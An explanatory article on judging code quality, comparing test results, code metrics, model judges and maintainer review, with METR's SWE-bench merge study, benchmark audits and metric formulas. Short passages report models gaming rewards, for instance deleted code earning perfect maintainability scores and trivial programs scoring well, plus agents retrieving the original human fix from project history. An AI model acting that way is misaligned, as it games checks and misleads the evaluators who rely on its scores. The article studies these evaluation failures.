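# Evaluating code quality and architecture with metrics and human review

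## Tests, metrics and human judgement

Evaluating software means judging how good a piece of code or its underlying design is. Part of this work can be automated with tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. No such test can show whether the next programmer can change the code safely or whether a design suits the load it must carry. People judge those qualities by reading, which takes time, and competent readers disagree. Language models have made the shortage of readers worse. They reduce the effort of producing a plausible change but leave the effort of evaluating it to maintainers, a complaint that *You can contribute if you* (2026) found in the contribution policies of open-source projects. Evaluators therefore combine tests with code metrics, written criteria, grading by language models and limited human review.

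A small case in METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows why tests alone fall short. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an AI agent a task that a human contributor had already completed for the JavaScript library stdlib-js. The task was to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several code units counts as one. The contributor had submitted a patch (a proposed change to a codebase) as a pull request, which puts the patch forward for review. The agent was not shown the contributor's 26 tests, but its version passes all of them, and METR describes the two implementations as functionally identical.

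METR's reviewers still judged the agent's patch unfit to merge as it stood. The agent wrote a new routine to count visible characters, although the library already has a function that does this. It also added type checks that METR considered redundant and a branch for a count of zero, which cannot occur because an earlier line sets the count to at least one. The patch had too few tests, poor documentation and formatting faults, and METR put the repair time at 15 minutes. These faults do not change what the function returns, but they matter to a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse patches, because every later reader must work out whether the new routine differs from the old one and whether the impossible branch guards against something real. Such cases are common. Maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing patches in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would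 not be merged into main* (2026).

### Correctness and the other qualities

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). It divides product quality into nine characteristics. Functional suitability means how well the product does what its users need. The other eight are maintainability, reliability, security, safety, compatibility, performance efficiency, flexibility (how well the product adapts to new conditions) and interaction capability, which earlier editions called usability. Tests mostly address functional correctness, the part of functional suitability that concerns accurate results. The agent's patch fell short on maintainability, which the standard defines as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product.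 The five parts of maintainability are modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that a functionally correct patch can also introduce fragile assumptions, weak exception handling or heavier resource use.

Tools can measure much of this. A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), gives formulas for response time, memory use, time between failures and the share of penetration attempts that a product withstands, all measured by running the system. It also highly recommends a direct measure of modifiability, which is the time modifications actually took divided by the time they were expected to take. But that result comes long after someone had to accept or reject the patch.

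So evaluators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they care about. One proxy in the draft is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code, stays below a threshold set by each project. Cyclomatic complexity is one of the best-known metrics in the field, but the draft puts this measure in its lowest category, for use at the user's discretion, because its reliability is unknown.

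The remaining questions need judgement, such as whether the documentation would help a newcomer, whether a new routine is worth adding to the existing ones, and whether an architecture fits the growth its owners expect. Explicit criteria can give that judgement structure. A criterion is one stated requirement that a piece of work meets or fails, or on which someone grades it. For example, the agent's patch would have failed the criterion "uses the library's existing helper functions". A full list of criteria for a task is called a rubric.

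### Four instruments and their errors

Tests take effort to write, but they then run quickly on any number of patches. Their results are usually repeatable, but flaky tests can both pass and fail on the same code, and *SWE-Prometheus* (2026) cites research in which this instability distorted engineering conclusions. Errors can also come from the software that processes test results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, in which fixing the program that reads the test logs alone changed the outcomes of 79 patches.

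Test suites typically miss behaviour for which nobody wrote a test. This leads to false positives, meaning bad work that the evaluation accepts. A second audit in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* took 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all the available developer tests showed that 68 of them were incorrect. The auditors also generated differential tests, which run a patch and the accepted human fix on the same input and compare the results. These flagged 260 patches, 215 of which the developer tests had not caught. A flag is weak evidence by itself. The auditors examined 77 flagged patches by hand and classed 22 as incorrect, four as correct and 51 as uncertain, since the intended result for an odd input is often unclear.

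Tests also produce false negatives by rejecting good work. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives examples of over-specific tests. One requires the exact wording of an error message that the original fix introduced. Another imports a helper function that exists only in that fix, so an equally correct patch without the helper fails.

Estimates of how often tests reject valid work vary widely. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, and they found valid work rejected on one of 27 issues. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of the tasks examined had tests that reject correct submissions. OpenAI looked for flawed tests in tasks that models often failed, where such tests should be more common, while METR counted only cases where the tests had actually rejected a good patch.

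Two rates summarise these errors. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are good, and recall is the share of good patches that the evaluation accepts. Of the 877 patches in the audit, at least 68 were wrongly accepted, so the benchmark tests' precision was at most 92% (809/877), counting only functional correctness. The audit included no rejected patches, which would have to be reviewed to measure recall.

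Static analysis tools inspect code without running it, to count complexity, style violations or likely faults. They cost almost nothing per patch and give the same output each time, but different tools give very different results. Kadam reports that on the same generated programs one security scanner, Bandit, flagged between 28% and 46%, while another, CodeQL, flagged between 9.1% and 17%. In a separate study, CodeQL found 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand, a recall (the share of real faults flagged) of 22.5%. Published rates deserve some suspicion. The makers of one security benchmark reported 96% precision (the share of warnings that are right) and 79% recall for their detector, but a later re-run on extracted snippets flagged only 562 of 1,916 samples labelled vulnerable. Kadam notes that neither figure comes from an independent audit. A formatting checker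 would have caught some of the faults in the agent's patch, but a count of branches or style violations cannot show whether the extra routine should exist.

A model judge, a language model prompted to grade work against stated criteria, can assess such questions in less time and for less money than a person. However, its scores can depend on how the code is presented. In one study that Kadam cites, every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. On a readability benchmark, judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Results like these are specific to particular models and prompts, so it makes sense to check each judge against people before relying on it.

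Human review remains the standard against which tests and metrics are judged, partly because reviewers notice problems that nobody thought to specify. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three language models build a multi-part bioinformatics program, then evaluated the results with tests, a code-quality tool and structured reviews by volunteer developers. The reviewers found problems, especially with readiness for production, that a correctness benchmark would have missed. Such studies are rare, according to Szych and Schwerk, because recruiting people and running the sessions takes a long time.

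Reviewers have blind spots too, and some refusals have little to do with the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed pull requests because the requests looked machine-made, or on principle. In most cases, the maintainer left no comment. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 refused fixes by AI agents and attributed 17.3% of the refusals to long inactivity and another 5.9% to other work that had superseded the fix. If a project's past acceptances and refusals are used as reference labels, the human judgements against which an automatic measure is checked, those labels will include such cases.

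### What "subjective" covers

People who call code quality subjective may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Standards vary between projects. According to *You can contribute if you*, the media server Jellyfin forbids text from language models in pull request descriptions and comments, while the pi-mono project accepts AI-written code from contributors who understand it. The same patch can therefore follow one project's rules and break another's, even if both projects agree about the code itself. Compliance is much easier to judge when the rule is written down. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) presents a benchmark of compliance with repositories' own policies. Two raters audited 150 of its checks and reached the same verdict on 141. They agreed 99.3% of the time on whether a check encoded the intended rule, because they could compare it with the quoted policy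 sentence. Most of their disagreements were about when a rule applies.

Trade-offs are harder to judge because more documentation does not settle them. In the stdlib-js example, the human version goes through the string twice, to count characters and then to cut it, and stores no list of positions. The agent's version goes through once but keeps every position in memory. Which is better depends on the strings people will pass in. METR found another case in the same library, in a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. The agent's version skips empty slots and the human's does not. The instructions did not specify either behaviour, and METR's reviewer could not say which was right. Adding reviewers does not help when there is no correct answer, but an evaluation can accept either answer, or someone with authority can state a priority in advance.

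The remaining problem is rater noise, where the same work, judged by the same standard, gets a different verdict from another person or on another day. METR asked current maintainers to review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without telling them where the patches came from. The maintainers accepted about 68%. They rated the average patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was over final details. Some of the rejections may not be noise, because the maintainers worked without the usual automated checks and standards may have changed since the original merge. Averaging over several reviewers reduces noise but not the other two problems.

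### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between reviewers flatters them, because two people who accepted patches at random would agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each person accepts. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 patches:

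| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A rejects | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 40 + 30 of the 100 patches, so $p_o = 0.70$. Each accepts 55% of the time. By chance, both would accept 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the patches and both would reject 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so $p_e = 0.505$. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. This means the reviewers achieved about 39% of the possible agreement beyond chance. That counts as "fair" on the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which is still the common reference.

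Those verbal bands mislead when one answer dominates. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders labelled 30 items and agreed on 93.3% of them for one category, yet kappa was only 0.474. These figures are consistent with both coders saying yes to 27 items, both saying no to one, and the same coder alone saying yes to the other two. Chance agreement is then 0.873, so high that two disagreements lower kappa from 1 to 0.474. The study judged such lopsided categories by raw agreement instead, with a threshold of 90%. The policy raters in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* had almost the same raw agreement, 94%, but a kappa of 0.72. Raw agreement and kappa are hard to interpret without each other and the share of items in each category. Kappa also applies only to two raters and unordered categories, whereas Krippendorff's alpha can handle more raters, graded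 scores and missing data.

### Three uses, three tolerances for error

The same evaluation can be used to report on a model, decide on a single patch or train a model. A report averages over many patches, so random errors largely cancel, and analysts can adjust for a known error rate. METR did this by dividing by its 68% baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Errors that favour one model's style over another's do not cancel, and they can reverse a ranking.

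Evaluation errors can average out over many patches, but not in a decision about a single patch. If the evaluation only sorts patches before human review, a false positive wastes some of a reviewer's time. If patches that pass are merged automatically, the same false positive goes into the product, so it makes sense to accept more false negatives to avoid it.

Flaws in a metric do the most harm in training, where the score becomes a reward, the number a model is trained to increase. A loophole that affects one patch in a thousand barely changes the results in a report, but a model that finds it in training will learn to produce such patches repeatedly. Kadam's review describes cases where deleted code earned a perfect maintainability score and where models learned to write trivial programs because those programs scored well.

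## Measuring the gap between passing tests and being accepted

Evaluators can check whether an automatic score can replace expert judgement by asking experts to judge already scored work blind and counting the disagreements. METR did most of this in March 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model the text of an old issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model's patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests.

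### Four maintainers, 95 issues

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from existing runs of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models (3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet). METR's per-model counts of test-passing patches total 265, and the other 31 match the number of patches in a side check on ones that had failed the tests.

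METR put each patch into a private copy of the project, rolled back to its state at the time of the issue, so that the maintainers could work in GitHub as usual. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR did not tell them where a patch came from, although they may have recognized some models by their style. No issue appeared twice in the same batch, and METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient on issues they had seen before.

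This review differed from a normal one in two ways. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks on the old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also had not prompted the models to write proper tests, so it asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review easier on the models.

For each model, METR then compared the share of issues on which its patch passed the tests with the share on which a maintainer would merge it. METR counted patches that failed the tests as refused. The baseline was the 47 human patches, of which the maintainers accepted only about 68%. In the table, "adjusted" means the maintainers' figure divided by the matching figure for human patches.

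| Comparison | Test score minus maintainer score (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All projects, unadjusted | 34.9 | 2.2 |
| All projects, adjusted | 24.2 | 2.7 |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The gap appears in every project, but it is more than twice as wide in pytest as in scikit-learn. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so these figures cannot show whether strictness comes from the project's standards or the individual maintainer's.

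Maintainers refused many patches over code quality, because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to a more serious problem with core functionality, meaning that the patch did not fix the issue even though it passed the tests. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

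METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These figures are rougher than the merge rates because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate.

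### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR divides the acceptance rate by 68%, which it treats as the rate a perfect set of patches would get from these reviewers, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

The two overall gaps determine the average test score, $T$, and the average merge rate, $M$. Solving $T - M = 34.9$ and $T - M/0.68 = 24.2$ gives a test score of about 58% and a merge rate of about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%.

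Whether the division is legitimate depends on how reviewers err. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's patches deserves merging. Maintainers accept a deserving patch with probability $s$ and an undeserving one with probability $f$. The acceptance rate $A$ is then

$$A = qs + (1-q)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{A-f}{s-f}$$

METR's formula, $A/s$, assumes that $f$ is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% corresponds to (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%. $f$ also probably differs between models. Reviewers waver over near misses but rarely over plain failures, so a model that produces many near misses will have more of its bad patches accepted.

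The formula also takes $s$ from human patches and applies it to AI patches. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which their own projects had merged. That would inflate the 68% and make the adjusted scores too low. But some human patches may fall short of the projects' current standards, which would mean that reviewers accept good work more than 68% of the time and that the adjusted scores are too high.

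The 68% baseline is also subject to chance, since it represents only 32 of 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. For the gap to disappear, the baseline would have to be about 39%, which seems unlikely because maintainers would then be refusing three in five good AI patches but only one in three human ones.

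METR also measured the gap in a way that depends less on the adjustment. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a threshold that about 85% of the human patches met. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points. So the gap is real for these models, but the 24.2 figure is less certain than its standard error suggests.

### Earlier and later models

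METR's August 2025 study, the source of the stdlib-js example, found a worse result. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks, 15 from stdlib-js and three from the Python testing library hypothesis. The model passed the human contributors' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as written. They estimated that fixing a patch would take 42 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that people had taken to do the tasks.

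Only four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults and one had a functional fault. Apart from functional faults, the patches that failed the tests had similar problems at similar rates, so in this small sample passing the tests was a poor indicator of the other qualities.

The zero in this study and the 2026 merge rates do not form a trend. The 2025 reviewers were METR's own staff, knew that the patches came from a model, and had no human baseline. They also counted missing tests as a fault, which the 2026 maintainers did not. The 2025 tasks were much larger. The original human patches changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The zero also comes from only four patches. If the true merge rate for test-passing patches were 39% (23/58, the unadjusted 2026 average),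 reviewers would still reject all four about one time in seven.

In the 2026 study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), but METR calls the evidence for this difference weak. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

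Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* tested whether merge rates had risen at all. It compared three descriptions of METR's data by leaving out one model at a time, predicting its merge rate from the others, and averaging the squared errors. A constant rate had the lowest error (0.0100), followed by a single step (0.0117) and a rising line (0.0129). The post concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year.

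Five models are too few to support that conclusion. A line fitted to four points often predicts a fifth badly, even when the trend is real. Readers commenting on *Are LLMs not getting better?* also objected that METR had mixed mid-range models with flagship ones and had included nothing after Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The re-analysis concerns only the trend and doesn't affect the 68% adjustment.

METR does not present its result as the limit of what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. According to The Decoder, co-author Joel Becker argued that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

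Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer review on models from late 2026. The nearest later evidence is *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark that, like FrontierCode, grades more than function. It uses separate tests to check requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility. Many repairs that passed the functional tests broke these requirements. This suggests that the problem has continued since METR's sample, but SWE-Gate doesn't measure how often maintainers would merge the repairs, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

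### When tests reject good work

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In 2024, OpenAI had annotators review a sample of the original SWE-bench, and they flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). For the repaired version, SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

Many faults survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. This audit is the source of the 59.4% in Kadam's review. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour missing from the task description. One such task came from a patch to the mathematics library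 SymPy that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% flaw rate among the 138 tasks cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated only 5% to 10%.

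Over-strict tests lower scores and also favor models that remember the original fix. One task from the web framework Django requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

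OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each one in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

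Some of these faults help models pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete work through. The agents' review put the share at 4.1%. The pass rate also suggests that models pass some broken tasks, because if 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, at least 10% of the tasks are both broken and passed. The share of broken tasks therefore cannot be used as an estimate of how often the tests wrongly pass or fail a solution.

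The company Datacurve tried to measure wrong test verdicts directly when it released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks across 91 repositories, each with a hand-written program that checks observable behaviour instead of a specific implementation. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and used a model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. The judge disagreed with SWE-Bench Pro's tests on about 32% of the attempts. By its assessment, the tests accepted wrong work in 8.5% of attempts and rejected correct work in 24%. For DeepSWE the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%, or 1.4% in total.

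The contrast is large, but Datacurve was grading its own product against a competitor, and no person set the reference verdicts. In an outside check, *Veritas* (2026) took the reference solutions for 106 DeepSWE tasks, deleted one block of changes at a time, and ran the checking programs on what was left. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. Even so, *Veritas* rates DeepSWE's checks as the strongest official ones it examined.

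The two results can both be true because Datacurve counted errors on patches that models had submitted, while *Veritas* searched for faulty patches that could pass the tests. Deleting some of the blocks may also have been harmless, since many of the single lines that *Veritas* removed in a similar trial were comments or documentation. Datacurve's kind of figure matters more for ranking today's models, but the gaps that *Veritas* found matter more once a model has a reason to look for them.

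### Checking an automatic score

An evaluator repeating this kind of study first needs random samples of both the patches that the score accepted and those it rejected, with a record of what share of each group the reviewers saw. The published work is weakest on sampling. METR did not choose its 31 test-failing patches at random, and OpenAI's engineers saw only the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the filter had flagged, so faults among the other 445 went uncounted. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) handled sampling better in an audit of another set of coding tasks. Two of its authors, unaware of the audit's verdicts, also judged 30 items that the audit had not flagged. One found problems in three of these items, and the other found problems in one.

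Next, the evaluator has to check how each patch was produced, because a copied human patch looks like good work and blind review cannot catch it. In 2025, METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. Datacurve found that two Claude Opus models had retrieved the original fix from the project's stored history in more than 12% of their SWE-Bench Pro attempts.

Reviewers should then judge the patches without knowing who wrote them or whether they passed the tests. METR could tell its maintainers that the patches had passed, but only because nearly all of them had. In a sample with both passing and failing patches, knowing the test results would influence the verdicts that the evaluator wants to compare with them.

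The same queue should include known-good patches, which give an estimate of $s$. They should resemble the other patches in size and difficulty, and ideally the reviewer should not have seen them before. Adding known-bad patches gives an estimate of $f$, which METR's design lacked. An easy way to make a known-bad patch is to delete part of a good one, if someone confirms that the missing part matters.

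Reviewers also need measurements for qualities they cannot see by reading the code, such as speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that AI agents had written and maintainers had merged. Nine of them brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

Stricter tests do not remove the need for this work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 60 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified but failed a tougher set of tests, and 30 that had passed both. A review by AI agents and the authors found that eight of the 60 were correct and had failed mostly because the tougher tests demanded details that the issue did not specify. It also found that three of the 30 patches that had passed both sets were wrong.

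Finally, the report should give precision and recall separately, since the same overall error rate can result from very different faults. Datacurve's 8.5% is a share of all attempts, so if half the attempts passed, 17% of the passes would be wrong. METR's averages imply a precision of about 39% before adjustment and 58% after it. Recall is much less certain. Applying METR's rate of one wrongly rejected issue in 27 to the 42% of attempts that failed the tests adds fewer than two good patches per hundred attempts to the 23 that the maintainers accepted, which gives a recall of about 93%. But one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would lower recall to about 74%.

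## Choosing code metrics and checking that they track quality

Evaluators can use code metrics to look, with little effort, for the verbose code and broken conventions that led METR's maintainers to reject many patches that passed the tests. Relying on a metric assumes that it tracks what reviewers would think of the code, but there is little evidence of this for several well-known metrics.

### How the main metrics work

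Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. Picture the function as a graph in which each node is a block of code and each edge is a possible jump between blocks. With $E$ edges, $N$ nodes and $P$ separate parts (one, for a single function), the complexity is

$$CC = E - N + 2P$$

Cyclomatic complexity can be calculated without drawing the control-flow graph. *Breakpoint* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, counts the decision points (conditionals, loops and exception handlers) and adds one. In METR's stdlib-js example, the agent's branch for a count of zero, which can't occur, raises the total by one, just as a necessary branch would.

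Halstead volume treats code as a string of operators, such as plus signs, and operands, such as variables and constants. If the string has $T$ symbols in total and $\eta$ distinct ones, the volume is

$$V = T \log_2 \eta$$

The line `x = x + 1` has five symbols, four of them distinct, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10.

Cognitive complexity is a newer metric that SonarSource, the company behind the code checker SonarQube, introduced in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes its scoring rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop or a conditional, adds 1, and a nested structure adds 1 more for every level of nesting. A loop containing one conditional therefore scores 3 in total. A switch statement with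 five cases adds only 1 to cognitive complexity but 5 to cyclomatic complexity (*GazePrinter*, 2026).

Other tools count rule violations. SonarQube had 391 active rules for Python when Szych and Schwerk used it. It turns the violations into grades from A to E for maintainability, reliability and security. Some rules combine several measurements. CodeScene, another commercial checker, reports a "brain method" when a long function also has high complexity and deep nesting, according to *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026).

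The Maintainability Index combines three of these quantities into one score, where higher is better. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) gives the usual formula, in which LOC is the number of lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm:

$$MI = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,CC - 16.2\ln LOC$$

Suppose a programmer cuts a 50-line function into five helpers of ten lines each:

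| | V | CC | LOC | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 63.4 | about 69 |
| Each helper | 200 | 2 | 10 | 171 − 27.6 − 0.5 − 37.3 | about 106 |

The average rises by about 36 points, nearly all of it from the logarithms. Cutting code into $k$ equal pieces adds $(5.2 + 16.2)\ln k$ to the average, which is 34.4 points when $k$ is five. Complexity contributes less than two points. The helpers contain five branches instead of the original nine, but putting the other four back would lower the average by only 0.2. The average would rise just as much if the programmer had cut the function at arbitrary points, so that a reader had to jump between five places to follow one calculation.

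The same thing happens in real code. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) reports metrics before and after a refactoring, a rewrite that changes the structure of code but not its behaviour. The main function's complexity fell from 17 to 3 and its index rose from 50 to 84, because most of its work moved into new functions. Across all the functions listed, the average index rose from 79 to 92, but the number of decision points also rose, from 23 to 27. The new version may well be better, but the higher index is poor evidence of that.

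### The size confound

Longer code has more of nearly everything that metrics count, and more faults. In *BioDefect* (2026), a dataset of functions from bioinformatics software, about 31% of the functions with 10 to 20 lines were defective, compared with 72% of those with 40 to 80 lines and over 83% of the longest. Any metric that grows with length will correlate with defects in this dataset, even if it measures only length.

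Khaled El Emam and colleagues tested whether class size explained the apparent success of a popular set of metrics for object-oriented code. It Will Never Work in Theory's *the confounding effect of class size* (2011) summarises their finding that the metrics had no predictive power once the researchers accounted for the number of lines. Herraiz and Hassan reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of open-source C code, where every complexity metric correlated highly with line count.

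The standard check is partial correlation, which *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) calls the gold standard for validating a metric. It estimates how strongly a metric $m$ and a quality measure $q$ are related after removing what both share with size $s$, usually the logarithm of the line count:

$$r_{mq\cdot s} = \frac{r_{mq} - r_{ms}\,r_{qs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ms}^2)(1-r_{qs}^2)}}$$

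Suppose complexity correlates with repair time at 0.50 and with size at 0.90, and size correlates with repair time at 0.55. The partial correlation between complexity and repair time, controlling for size, is (0.50 − 0.495) / 0.364, or about 0.01, so measuring complexity adds almost nothing to counting lines.

Recent work on generated code supports the same conclusion. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics provided little information after controlling for size. However, *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) reports a study of 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects in which metrics improved predictions of which methods would change, even after controlling for size. The findings are compatible if the improvement was small, because a sample that large can reveal a tiny effect. Frequent change is also an imperfect sign of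 bad code, since programmers may edit a method often because its feature is in demand.

Controlling for size can also be too strict. Branches add lines, so some of the harm from complexity shows up as length, and the calculation attributes all of that harm to size. A metric that fails the test may still be related to quality, but it is redundant with a line count, which is easier to explain.

Dividing the number of violations by program length can replace a bias against long programs with a bias against short ones. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports violations per hundred lines for programs that models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive-programming tasks. The Python checker Pylint found an average of 5.2 violations in Qwen3-235B's correct solutions to easy tasks and 13.9 in its correct solutions to hard tasks, but violations per hundred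 lines fell from 45.7 to 33.8. This rate also fell for the other nine models in the study's detailed results. One likely reason is that some rules, such as the one requiring a description at the top of a file, can apply only once per file and so add more to the rate in a short program.

### Do the metrics match what people experience?

Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested whether cognitive complexity tracks how hard code is for people to understand. They searched for experiments with published data and found ten they could use, covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. For each experiment, they correlated the snippets' complexity scores with participants' average results, then pooled the correlations. If the metric works, snippets with higher scores should take longer to understand, be rated less understandable and lead to fewer correct answers.

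| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rated understandability | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

All three pooled correlations have the expected sign, but only the one for time is large. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for difficult code by spending longer on it, which would leave their accuracy almost unchanged. The results therefore give some support for using the metric to predict reading time, but much less for using it to predict whether maintainers will misread the code.

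Even the 0.54 should be interpreted cautiously because the analysis did not adjust for snippet length, and longer snippets usually have more control flow and take more time to read. The snippets were also simple. In seven of the ten datasets, none scored above 10, so the analysis provides little evidence about the complex functions that a checker is supposed to find.

This is still better evidence than most metrics have. An earlier experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, covering code, documentation and developers' experience, and found that none captured understandability. Only one had even a weak correlation with time (0.11). SonarSource's own evidence for cognitive complexity came from 22 open-source projects. It counted a development team as accepting the metric if the team fixed code that the tool had flagged as too complex. The acceptance rate was 77%, but developers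 may change code just to clear a warning.

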